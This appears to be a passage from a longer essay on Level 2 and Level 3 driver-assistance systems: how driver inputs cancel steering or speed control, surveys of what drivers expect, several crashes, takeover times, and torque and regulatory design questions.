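In a Level 2 system, the driver's input may turn off the steering assistance but not the speed control, or the reverse. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared the owner's manuals of cars from nine makers, model years 2021 to 2023, in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (2024). When the driver steered, five of the nine switched off the steering assistance, but all nine kept controlling speed and distance. When the driver braked, all nine stopped controlling speed and distance, and five also stopped steering. Pressing the accelerator ended speed control in about half of them, in some only after a long press.

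There is a good reason to keep the speed control running when a driver steers. If it cut out too, the car would begin to slow while she was avoiding the pothole, perhaps sharply in an electric car with strong regenerative braking. Neither she nor the driver behind would expect that.

The drawback appears when she wants to take over completely. Suppose she steers onto an exit ramp, feels the lane assistance disengage and concludes that she has switched everything off. She lifts her foot to slow down for the bend, but the car holds its set speed. Something similar happened to Degani with his cruise control, but he had forgotten about the system, whereas she believes she has just turned it off.

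Braking can produce the opposite mistake. In five of the nine makes, a driver who brakes takes over the steering as well as the speed. If she brakes before a bend, she may assume that she has taken over only the speed.

Pressing the accelerator can also count as an override. A blog at Marquette Law School says the driver in the *Benavides* case, which ended in a $242 million verdict against Tesla in 2025, "overrode" Autopilot this way. But a driver can override the speed control while leaving the steering to the car, so someone who hears only that Autopilot was overridden can't tell whether the driver had taken over the steering.

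### What 838 people expected

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 838 drivers online, mostly in the United States and Britain, between December 2022 and February 2023. Respondents considered an imaginary car at Level 2 and at Level 3. For each input, they chose whether the driver or the car would mainly perform each task afterwards. The table gives the share who chose the driver.

| Driver's input | Steering, Level 2 | Speed, Level 2 | Steering, Level 3 | Speed, Level 3 |
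|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | 77% | 87% | 52% | 83% |
| Steering wheel | 94% | 46% | 85% | 43% |
| Accelerator | 44% | 86% | 41% | 82% |

Most people expected that using a control would let them take over the function it normally governs, but they disagreed about the other functions. After a steering input, they split almost evenly on who would control the speed, although steering does not return speed control to the driver in any of the nine makes. Fewer than 3 percent of answers were "I don't know". Many people were therefore probably sure of a rule that might not apply in their next car.

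The more dangerous of these mistakes is to believe that the car is steering when it isn't, because the driver may then do nothing in a bend. A driver who wrongly believes that she is steering alone will keep steering, and at worst she can expect an odd pull on the wheel. The most worrying answers at Level 2 therefore came from the 23 percent who expected the car to keep steering after they braked, since in most of the makes it would not.

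The survey probably exaggerates some of the confusion. Its introduction told people that the actions described could turn the automation off, which may have pushed them toward answering "the driver". Only 229 of the 838 had used both adaptive cruise control and steering assistance, so most were guessing about a combination they had never tried. The word "mainly" is also hard to apply when the driver and the car steer together. Kim and colleagues point out that, in a car with weak assistance, the driver may do most of the steering even while the system is active, which would make many of the 94 percent right.

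At Level 3, people more often expected the car to carry on. While 23 percent said they would not keep their hands on the wheel after turning it to override the car, 85 percent said the driver would then be steering. The shares total more than 100 percent, so a few people apparently expected to steer without hands. They may only have answered carelessly, but if a car cancels its steering after an override and the driver then lets go, neither is steering.

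Fewer than 10 percent of survey respondents thought the car would remain responsible for any of the tasks after asking the driver to take over. The confusion was about how to accept the request. Allowed to choose several methods, 73 percent said they would put their hands on the wheel, 55 percent would brake, 46 percent would turn the wheel and 34 percent would press a button. The test car in Gothenburg required drivers to press buttons, but two of them moved their hands on the rim instead, which, judging by the survey, is what most people would do first.

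Kim and colleagues want carmakers to adopt one consistent logic for these transitions. That would help people who rent cars or change brands, but carmakers would also need to choose a good rule, because they could all follow one that half of drivers would guess wrong.

### Cancelling by accident

A car can detect that the driver has turned the steering wheel, but detecting whether the turn was intentional is much harder. A crash in New Jersey shows what may happen when a driver turns the wheel unintentionally.

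At about 11:30 in the morning on 2 November, a Tesla Model Y heading north on Route 206 in Montgomery Township crossed the centre line and hit two trucks, according to the police report cited in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ Tesla driver did makeup on Autopilot before crashing into trucks*. It narrowly missed the cab of a tractor-trailer and struck its wheels. The truck leaked fuel and spilled garbage over the road, and both truck drivers had back pain afterwards. The article doesn't give the year, but it was probably 2026, because the station's morning bulletin, *Don't do this in your Tesla*, carried the crash alongside news of a school-funding consultation under way that autumn.

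The Tesla's driver told police that she had been driving on Autopilot for about 20 minutes at roughly 45 mph. She was doing her makeup, and the car crashed when she shifted up in her seat to fix her eyes. Investigators concluded that she had likely grabbed the steering wheel to move herself, which stopped Autopilot and made the car veer. Police charged her with reckless driving, careless driving and failing to stay in her lane.

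"Likely" is appropriate because New Jersey 101.5 mentions no data from the car, but a simple calculation supports part of the police account. If Autopilot had merely stopped while the car was pointing 1 degree away from its lane, the car would have drifted sideways at 0.35 metres per second and taken about 2.4 seconds to cover the 0.85 metres to the centre line. A pull on the wheel better explains a sudden veer. That pull would have turned the car toward the trucks and also switched off Autopilot, which could have steered it back.

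If the Model Y worked as described in the 2023 Model 3 manual that Kim and colleagues read, its speed control also stayed on, so the car would not have slowed by itself.

A cooperative system might have done better because it would still have been on when she let go. It could not have stopped someone from using the wheel as a handle, since it has to yield to a strong pull, and with a truck only a second or two away, staying on may not have been enough. The policy does not excuse the driver, either. She was not watching the road, and she told police that she expected the car to sense if she closed her eyes for too long and fell asleep.

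A driver in an earlier New Jersey crash made the opposite complaint. In 2019, a Tesla on Route 1 in North Brunswick ran off the road between an exit and the lanes ahead. Alexander reports in *Tesla in 'autopilot' mode crashes on Route 1, cops say* that the driver told police he had tried to regain control and the car would not let him. Tesla replied that it knew of no case in which Autopilot had refused to disengage, and that a driver can override it "by lightly touching the steering wheel or brakes". If this is literally true, a driver can also cancel Autopilot accidentally by shifting in her seat, which is the Route 206 problem.

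A driver may take over by steering without knowing it. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's Level 2 system for ordinary streets as well as highways. Some described "random disengagements", in which the system stopped and the driver had no idea why. Nordhoff and De Winter class these as started by the system. But a driver who hadn't felt their knee push the wheel would describe the same thing, and the interviews could only record what drivers noticed.

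### Why drivers switch off on purpose

In the same interviews, drivers said they took over because they expected the system to fail, or because it moved the wheel erratically or steered toward traffic in the next lane. Some disengaged it because a passenger was uncomfortable or because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other drivers. Others did so because they enjoyed driving.

Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their volunteers from online Tesla communities. Of those they interviewed, 91 percent were men and 30 percent were engineers, so the list is better evidence that these reasons exist than of how common each one is. The interviewers also asked about disengaging by any control.

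Still, drivers' reasons for steering call for different responses. A driver who expects the assistance to fail at the next junction wants it off until she has passed the junction. A driver who wants 40 centimetres more room beside a truck would like it to stay on. Both turn the wheel, perhaps equally hard at first. Waiting makes the two cases a little easier to distinguish, because the second driver stays in her lane and soon returns to the middle, but for the first second or so any policy relies on a guess.

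### Does cancelling teach drivers to keep still?

If every small steering correction switches lane centering off, a driver who gives 30 trucks a little extra room on a long trip has to press a button 30 times to switch it back on. She could avoid this by leaving the wheel alone. A system that switches off as soon as the driver steers may therefore train her not to steer, even though she will have to steer when the car makes a mistake.

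PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists one of IIHS's rating criteria as lane centering that does not switch off automatically when the driver adjusts the steering. The article also reports IIHS's view that there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. If so, keeping lane centering on has little value in itself, and the case for cooperative steering depends on how it affects the driver.

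To test this, Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners online between August 2023 and March 2024, about 315 each for Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan. The owners watched three videos, filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own make with the assistance on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup towing a loaded trailer that was touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer first swerved in and out of their lane. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would have their hands on the wheel.

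| Owners of cooperative systems, compared with the others | Clear road | Steady trailer | Swerving trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Would keep their hands off the wheel | Similar | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences. For example, if 20 in every 100 owners of cancelling systems would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer, a 40 percent reduction would mean that 12 in every 100 owners of the other systems would have done so.

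The pattern fits the argument. Hands-free driving does not easily explain it, because each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving (Ford's or GM's) and one that required hands on the wheel (Nissan's or Tesla's). Mueller and colleagues also cite several studies in which drivers whose hands were already on the wheel responded faster and made smaller corrections.

But the owners chose their cars, and there were only two makes on each side, so any difference between people who buy Teslas and Cadillacs and people who buy Fords and Nissans would look like an effect of the steering policy. The owners were also sitting at a screen when they said what they would do, so passing a swerving trailer put them in no danger.

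A third result makes the explanation harder to accept. Most owners in every group thought their system stayed on when they steered, including the Tesla and GM owners, whose systems did not. Drivers who believe this can hardly be avoiding steering for fear of switching the system off. Mueller suggests the design implicitly influences drivers whatever they believe about it. That is possible, since people pick up habits without being able to state the rule behind them. But the results could also look like this if the policy had no effect and the buyers differed between groups.

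Researchers could decide between the two with an experiment. They would give the same drivers the same car for several weeks under each policy, changing only the software, and record how often the drivers steered and where they kept their hands.

### Who is steering?

Defenders of cancelling say that it keeps the roles clear. Once the driver steers, she alone controls the wheel until she turns the system back on. When a system stays active, she and the motor both turn the wheel, and she may not know how much of the steering she is doing.

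The survey also poses a problem for this argument. To take part, owners had to find the place on a picture of their dashboard that shows whether the system is helping to steer, and 1,491 people failed the screening questions. Those who passed could read the display, yet most Tesla and GM owners were still wrong about what their car does when they steer. If cancelling is meant to make the roles clear, it had not done so for them. They made the more dangerous mistake of thinking the car would still be steering. The survey shows that they misunderstood the rule, but not that they would be confused while driving, when a sound or symbol might correct them in time.

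How unclear shared steering feels depends on who supplies the torque. Suppose the tyres resist with 6 N·m in a bend, the ordinary power steering supplies 4 N·m and lane centering adds 1.5 N·m (again, invented numbers). The driver has to supply the remaining 0.5 N·m. If lane centering drops out, she suddenly has to supply 2 N·m, four times as much, and she will feel the wheel start to straighten. Steering along with the system makes a silent dropout easier for her to notice than a grey symbol would.

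Suppose the driver is already supplying the whole 2 N·m and the car is exactly where the software would put it, so lane centering adds nothing. If it switches off, she feels no change, and she may relax her hands ten seconds later, believing it is still on. The objection to cooperation holds for this driver, and only a display or a sound can warn her.

### What the display and the wheel should tell her

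Carsten and Martens borrow four qualities that an interface needs to keep surprises rare. The driver should be able to see the system's state (observability), anticipate what it will do (predictability), influence it (directability), and get information early enough to act on it (timeliness). They count the feel of the steering wheel as part of the interface, along with the screens and sounds.

After a driver turns the wheel, observability requires separate indicators for steering and speed assistance, because many cars stop one and continue the other. A single "assistance on" symbol would be accurate but wouldn't show which one is still active. Carsten and Martens think a driver should be able to see whether a function is active in one short glance. They also consider the SAE levels far too coarse to show to drivers, who want to know which tasks the car is doing.

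To be predictable, the system must show the driver what it will do next. Drivers need to act differently when steering assistance is off until they press the button than when it is paused and will return, so the two states should not share the same grey steering-wheel icon. A car that pauses assistance could also show what must happen before it resumes. For the driver beside the truck, an arrow toward the middle of the lane would show why lane centering had not come back.

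A timely warning matters most when the driver is about to relax her hands. Carsten and Martens found that some cars sounded a warning only if the driver's hands were off the wheel when the assistance stopped. That spares an attentive driver needless beeps, but it is the wrong rule after an override, because she is steering and her hands are on the wheel. She hears nothing, finishes her manoeuvre and lets go. A short, quiet tone when the steering assistance ends would add little annoyance, and the car could repeat it if she loosened her grip while the assistance was still off.

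The driver can feel some of what lane centering is doing through the steering wheel. When lane centering resumes, a tone should sound first, and then the torque should grow from zero over about a second, so that the driver can feel it and refuse it by holding the wheel firmly. While the driver and the system steer together, a light, steady pull toward the middle of the lane lets her feel that the system is on and where it would steer if she let go. If designers remove that pull to make the wheel feel natural, the driver loses this information.

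Directability is the hardest to get right, because the car uses one sensor to detect both whether the driver is paying attention and whether she wants to take over. Some cars check her attention by requiring a steering input. If steering also cancels the assistance, she has to turn the wheel hard enough to show that she is there but not hard enough to switch the assistance off. Drivers in Nordhoff and De Winter's study described failures at the lower limit, when Autopilot disengaged although they were supervising it. The New Jersey crash, if the police are right, was a failure at the upper limit. A touch sensor in the rim would let the car check for hands without requiring torque.

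The regulators' terms are less precise than a driver's display needs to be. UN Regulation 171 counts a system in stand-by as "on". That is workable for approving a car, but a dashboard that used the same definition would look the same before and after the driver stopped the assistance. The regulation's temporary drop to Level 1 covers partial cancellation only when the speed control stops and the steering assistance continues. After a driver steers around a pothole, the speed control is usually still running and she has to do the steering herself. A change in the system's formal level does not make her aware of this.

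## When the system hands control back

After a driver takes over by steering, the car follows one of the three policies described above. When the system starts the handover, the driver depends on a takeover request, which the car can send only if its data shows that the system is failing. In the roadworks case, the data shows no failure because the software detects the old white lines with high confidence.

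Martens and van den Beukel (2013), in *The road to automated driving*, list roadworks, where several markings lie close together, among the places where automated lane keeping may fail. They write that the system must then give the driver a timely warning. The driver needs one, but software that is following the wrong markings cannot give it, because it cannot detect that they are wrong.

### The request that never comes

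Suppose the lane software gives every boundary it detects a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the car sends a takeover request when the score falls below 0.5. Suppose also that a worn line that correctly marks the lane scores 0.6, while the bright old line in the roadworks scores 0.95 because the score measures how closely something resembles a lane line. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would produce a request on the road with the worn line, where the steering was correct, but still none in the roadworks. To catch the old line, the threshold would have to be above 0.95, and the car would then send requests on nearly every road.

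A car could also try to predict that it is about to leave the conditions it was built for. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, propose a warning whenever

Pr(G is outside the design limits k steps from now | data so far) > threshold

where G stands for conditions such as the type of road, the weather and the car's speed. With their example of ten steps of half a second each, the car looks five seconds ahead. A lower threshold produces an ordinary warning and a higher one a critical warning.

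This prediction should work for thickening fog, but it is much weaker against a misread line because it starts from the same camera data that the system misread. If those data appear to show clear lane lines, the calculated probability of trouble is low.

Ríos Insua and colleagues also propose a more promising warning, triggered when the sensors detect something that was very unlikely under the previous forecast. If the middle of the lane appears to jump a metre sideways in half a second, the software has probably switched to a different line. But there is no jump to detect if the software has followed the white lines all along and the yellow lines diverge from them gradually. The researchers tested their method only in a simulation.

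### What works without a request

The torque cap described earlier protects the driver even when the software does not detect its own error, but it also weakens the correction when the software is right. A similar limit on sideways acceleration caused the Passat on the airfield to stop steering halfway round its bend, when steering was still needed.

Comparing the camera with a second source can reveal the error itself. Martens and van den Beukel describe a ship that lacked such a comparison. In 1995 the *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket because its satellite navigation antenna had become disconnected and the equipment went on showing where the ship was supposed to be. Two small letters on a display were the only sign of this. The crew relied on the equipment and did not check it by looking outside.

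For a car, the second source could be a detailed map of the lanes. Suppose that on 1,000 stretches of road the camera picks the wrong lane on 20 and the map is wrong on 50, and that these errors are independent. If the car steers only where the two agree, it avoids 19 of the 20 camera errors. But it also stops steering on about 49 stretches where the camera is right and the map is wrong, so the driver would get more than two needless requests to take over for every useful one.

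Roadworks are worse than this, because the map and the camera can both be wrong in the same way. An outdated map shows the permanent lanes, which the old white lines still mark, so the map would match the camera's mistake. A radar that tracked the cars ahead onto the yellow lines would be a better check, if there were cars ahead. At Mountain View, however, even a fairly old map could have helped, because the gore was a permanent part of the road and no lane ran through it.

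If the driver holds the wheel against a correction for a full second, the car can also treat that as evidence that the correction is wrong. Suppose the software picks the wrong lane line in 50 of every 1,000 corrections. Drivers resist for a second in 90 percent of those cases, and also in 10 percent of the cases where the software is right, perhaps because they mean to cross the line or because a sleeping driver's arm is weighing on the wheel. A car that stopped correcting after a second of resistance would drop 45 of the 50 wrong corrections, but also 95 of the 950 correct ones.

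On these numbers, the software is right in about two thirds of the cases in which the driver resists. That is a poor reason for the car to keep steering against the driver, since most of those drivers probably know what they are doing and lose nothing when it yields. Yielding mainly endangers a driver who has fallen asleep with a heavy arm on the wheel.

The car could also adjust for where it is. If half of all corrections in roadworks are wrong, then when the driver resists one for a second, the software is wrong nine times out of ten. A car that has detected traffic cones or a temporary speed limit could therefore stop using the disputed lane line altogether instead of only yielding to the driver for a moment.

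The system might also store the places where the driver has overridden it. The driver at Mountain View had steered back from what was apparently the same gore twice in the four weeks before his fatal crash. With those locations stored, the car could have warned him on the third approach without having to identify the error in its model of the road. The drawback is that it would also give needless warnings, such as at places where the driver had once steered around a pothole.

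### From the warning to steady steering

When the system does detect a limit, the time available is the distance to that limit divided by the car's speed. At 116 km/h, or 32.2 metres per second, a car that recognises a barrier 150 metres ahead will reach it in 4.7 seconds. Recognising it at 300 metres would give 9.3 seconds, which is a larger gain than any change to the dashboard can provide.

The warning must then reach a driver who may be looking elsewhere. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when a request included sound or vibration than when it was only visual. Few studies made that comparison directly, but the result is consistent with GM's test, in which most drivers missed a flashing green light.

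Next the driver has to get her hands to the wheel. In another experiment, Zhang and some of her colleagues found that drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive the request and work out what it meant. The movement takes longer still if the driver is holding a phone, because she has to put it somewhere first.

Once her hands are on the wheel, the driver still has to understand the situation, which Martens and van den Beukel break into four parts: the state of the road, the traffic around her, the state of the car and the route ahead. She also needs to know which functions are still running. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) found that some drivers were confused about which mode they were in after Level 3 disengaged. This study is almost certainly the Gothenburg drive described earlier, so it adds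 detail about the same drivers rather than a second sample.

That confusion matters for steering because a driver coming out of Level 3 could be in Level 2 or driving manually. If she thinks Level 2 is holding the lane when nothing is, she will rest her hands on the wheel without steering.

The last step is to steer the car steadily, but most studies of takeover time stop measuring before then. A widely used criterion ends the measurement when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can therefore record a fast time even if she steers the wrong way or acts at the wrong moment.

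### How long drivers take

The 129 studies produced 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the slow end, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared conditions within the same study, which shows the effect of one change at a time.

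| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s longer |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |

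The factor in the first row explains much of the spread. Drivers who have more time check their mirrors and settle into position first, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. Short times tend to come from emergencies. Several of the studies found fast but hazardous responses, with violent braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental load. An engineer who chose the warning with the shortest average takeover time could easily choose the one that startles drivers most.

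Drivers who received no takeover request took, on average, little more than half a second longer to respond, but this figure may understate the danger. Timing in those experiments started at a visible event, such as a stationary car in the lane, whereas a driver whose car is following an obsolete line may see nothing unusual until the wheel moves. The averages also exclude participants who did not react at all and would have crashed.

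There are other reasons not to apply the 2.72-second figure to a real car. Only five of the studies used one, and nearly all the others used simulators, where nobody gets hurt. Most studies had participants take over several times, and they were about a second faster the second time. An owner may face her first real emergency after months of uneventful driving, without that practice. Zhang and colleagues also left out experiments that required a hand on the wheel, so the figure does not describe ordinary hands-on lane centering, where drivers should be faster.

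The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. As an illustration, suppose a request produces a mean takeover time of 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side. About 2 percent of drivers would need more than 7 seconds, and about one in 370 would need more than 10. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread.

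Earlier reviewers suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, or that 10 seconds is adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any figure, because average times cannot show how often the slowest drivers would crash. They would rather use longer-range sensors to give drivers more time than keep redesigning the warning. Recognising the barrier from 150 metres further away adds 4.7 seconds, more than three times the largest effect in the table.

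### When the car responds differently

Even a driver who takes over in time may steer badly if how the car responds to steering has changed since she last steered. *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (Russell, Harbott and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this in a real car, and *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (Russell, 2015) gives the details.

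How sharply a car turns for a given movement of the steering wheel depends on its speed. In a steady bend,

turning rate / steering-wheel angle = v / (N(L + Kv²))

where v is the speed, L the length between the axles and N the steering ratio, meaning how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. K describes the car's handling. It is zero for a neutral car and positive for one that understeers, or turns less sharply at speed than a neutral car would.

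Testing at motorway speed would have been dangerous, so the researchers kept the speed at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) and changed the steering ratio, N, from 15 to 2. This made the steering 7.5 times as sensitive. Speeding up from about 14 to 108 km/h has the same effect in a neutral-steering car.

Ten drivers made lane changes on a short course marked with cones. After each run the car steered itself back to the start while the driver worked the pedals, so every run began with the car handing the steering back to the driver. The drivers made four runs with normal steering, ten with sensitive steering and six with normal steering again.

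In the first run with sensitive steering, the drivers moved the wheel back and forth much more often and the car moved less smoothly. These effects shrank over the following runs, and by the tenth there was no statistically significant difference from normal steering. With ten drivers, a small difference could have gone undetected, and the averages on two of the four measures had not quite returned to their starting level. When the normal steering came back, the drivers at first reached their largest steering angle too late, because they had adjusted to the sensitive steering.

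No driver missed the lane change, but Kubota (2016), writing for Stanford University, reports that their steering suffered even though they all knew about the steering change beforehand and could try it out on the straight. A message such as "steering is more sensitive now" would therefore not be enough, because drivers had to learn the new response by steering.

The change in the experiment was larger than most drivers would experience. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles and a K of 0.003, an illustrative value for moderate understeer, going from 9 to 67 mph makes the steering about 3.9 times as sensitive, roughly half the change in the experiment. A driver who switches on lane centering at 110 km/h and takes over at the same speed experiences no such change.

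The result applies best to a system such as BMW's Personal Pilot, which a driver may switch on in slow traffic and which hands back control when the traffic speeds up. At 60 km/h, the steering is several times as sensitive as it was when she last steered, at 10 km/h. She may also have been reading, whereas the drivers in Russell's experiment were watching the course and controlling the speed. The experiment therefore measured only the difficulty of steering, not the difficulty of returning from another task.

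Russell and colleagues also changed the torque needed to turn the wheel, and found that drivers returned to their previous steering without needing time to adapt. This doesn't show that a sudden change of torque is harmless, because those drivers had the new torque from the beginning of a run, while a driver whose lane centering cuts out may feel the change halfway round a bend.

### Why the torque should fade

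Suppose lane centering is steering a car round a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres at 110 km/h, and the driver's hands are resting on the wheel without helping. If the steering torque stops at once and the car runs straight on, it moves toward the outside of the bend at 0.93 metres per second squared. If the torque fades steadily over two seconds, and the car's turning fades in proportion, the sideways movement after t seconds is only

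x = 0.93t³ / (6 × 2)

until the fade is complete. Real steering would not follow this exactly, but the difference is large enough to survive a good deal of error.

| Time after the system begins to let go | Sideways movement, sudden stop | Sideways movement, two-second fade |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.47 m | 0.08 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.05 m | 0.26 m |
| 2.0 s | 1.87 m | 0.62 m |

A car in the middle of a normal lane has about 0.85 metres to spare. A driver who responds after 1.5 seconds is still well inside her lane if the steering assistance fades out, but already over the line if it stops suddenly. During the fade, she can also feel from the growing weight in the wheel how much steering she has to supply.

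Fading out the steering assistance over a fixed time is not enough when the driver's hands are off the wheel. If she needs 2.72 seconds to take over, the average in the pooled studies, the car will have moved about 1.5 metres sideways despite the fade. The system should therefore keep steering until it detects that she is holding the wheel and applying torque, and only then gradually reduce its share of the steering.

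This rule is wrong when the system is steering toward an old white line. If nobody resisted, a mistaken push that accelerates the car sideways at 0.88 metres per second squared would move it another 1.2 metres during a two-second fade, compared with 7 centimetres during a half-second one. The software cannot detect whether its steering is mistaken, but the driver's torque gives a good indication. The system should let go within about half a second if she is pushing against it, and take longer if she is pushing the same way or hardly at all. VinFast's remedy for the VF 8 combined its slower transition with a lower override force.

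### Two seconds at 116 km/h

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier beside roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China. Three people in the car died. The roadworks had closed the car's lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway.

According to the timeline Xiaomi published a few days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its navigation-based driver assistance on. The system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow the car. About a second later the driver took over, steering and braking. The car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, and the last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h.

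In two seconds at 116 km/h, a car covers 64 metres. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 65 metres to stop. A driver who braked with full force at the instant of the warning might just have stopped in time. A driver who took one second to react would have used half the distance before braking and hit the barrier at about 82 km/h. A ten-second warning would have given the driver 322 metres, enough to look up, find the diversion and steer into it.

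The driver in this account responded in one second, well under the average in the pooled studies but too late to prevent the crash. The timeline comes from the company whose system was steering, and it shows what the car sent out, not what the driver saw or understood. If the times are right, a louder warning would have made little difference, because the detection came too late.

This failure differed from the one in Mountain View because here the system detected the danger and warned the driver. Xiaomi also said that the automatic emergency braking on that version of the car did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, which are common at roadworks. A buyer might reasonably have expected the emergency brake to cover what the driver assistance missed.

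### Ten seconds by regulation

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, gives the driver more time. After a takeover request, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop. It may begin sooner if the system fails severely.

An obstacle may be less than ten seconds away when the car detects it. If a Level 3 car detects a barrier four seconds ahead, the regulation requires it to brake or steer by itself while the driver is still putting down her book. The main difference from the SU7 is who must deal with those four seconds. In a Level 2 car like the SU7, the driver must, because she is supposed to have been watching all along and to need no notice.

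In September 2025, about six months after the crash, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft mandatory requirements for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2 systems. It planned to apply them from 2027. Under the draft, cars would monitor both the driver's hands and gaze, and warn drivers who let go or look away. These requirements are meant to keep the driver ready before anything goes wrong, whereas Regulation 157 mostly protects the driver afterwards.

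Both approaches have gaps. Ten seconds of continued driving doesn't help if the car follows the wrong line during that time without having issued a takeover request. A driver with her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road may still get only two seconds' warning of a barrier. Monitoring also works only if the car can detect what the driver is doing.

### When the car misreads the driver

In June 2026 Ford recalled 1,013 Lincoln Nautilus SUVs from the 2019 model year because their lane centering might not detect that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for a long time. According to NHTSA's *Steering Wheel Hands-Off Detection Alerts May Fail* (2026), workshops had repaired these cars incorrectly under an earlier recall. A driver could let go of the wheel and get none of the intended warnings, which may increase the risk of a crash.

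The remedy is new software for the power-steering control module. That suggests the car uses steering torque to detect the driver's hands, although NHTSA does not describe the method. If so, the torque threshold is as hard to set as the one for an override. It has to be high enough that bumps in the road don't register as hands, but low enough that the car doesn't warn drivers who are holding the wheel lightly on a straight road.

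A Volkswagen driver seems to have had the second problem. Motor1's *Woman’s Volkswagen Repeatedly Brake-Checks Her. Then She Realizes The Strange Reason Why* describes a video in which she drives at 70 mph with her right hand on a spinner knob, a handle attached to the rim for steering with one hand, and a few of her fingers touching the wheel itself. A message to take over the steering appears on the dashboard, and some seconds later the car brakes sharply. She wrote that this happened several times on every trip.

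The braking is a deliberate part of the car's Emergency Assist. According to Volkswagen's *Emergency assist*, the system monitors steering-wheel activity and sends alerts if it detects that the driver's hands are off the wheel and she is not actively driving. Volkswagen's Australian website describes acoustic warnings and "braking jolts", followed by a controlled stop if the driver still seems unresponsive. This could prevent a crash if the driver has fainted, but if she is steering, the car brakes suddenly in motorway traffic for no reason.

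Many viewers blamed the knob. The driver, who uses it because of a disability, told Motor1 that the knob had no effect and that the cause was a software malfunction, which had since been corrected. She said the system now reacts only when the car has been steering itself for a long time. Volkswagen had not replied when the article appeared, so her explanation has not been independently confirmed.

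A steering knob could affect whether the car detects the driver's hands, depending on the sensor. A hand on a knob can turn the wheel as firmly as a hand on the rim, so a torque sensor should detect either one when the driver steers. A touch sensor in the rim might miss a hand holding only the knob. Carmakers would have to test such sensors with the equipment that disabled drivers use.

The false alarms also make real warnings less effective. A driver who gets the message "take over steering" several times a trip, while she is already steering, learns to ignore it. If lane centering later drops out in a bend, she will see the same message and have good reason to think it is wrong again.
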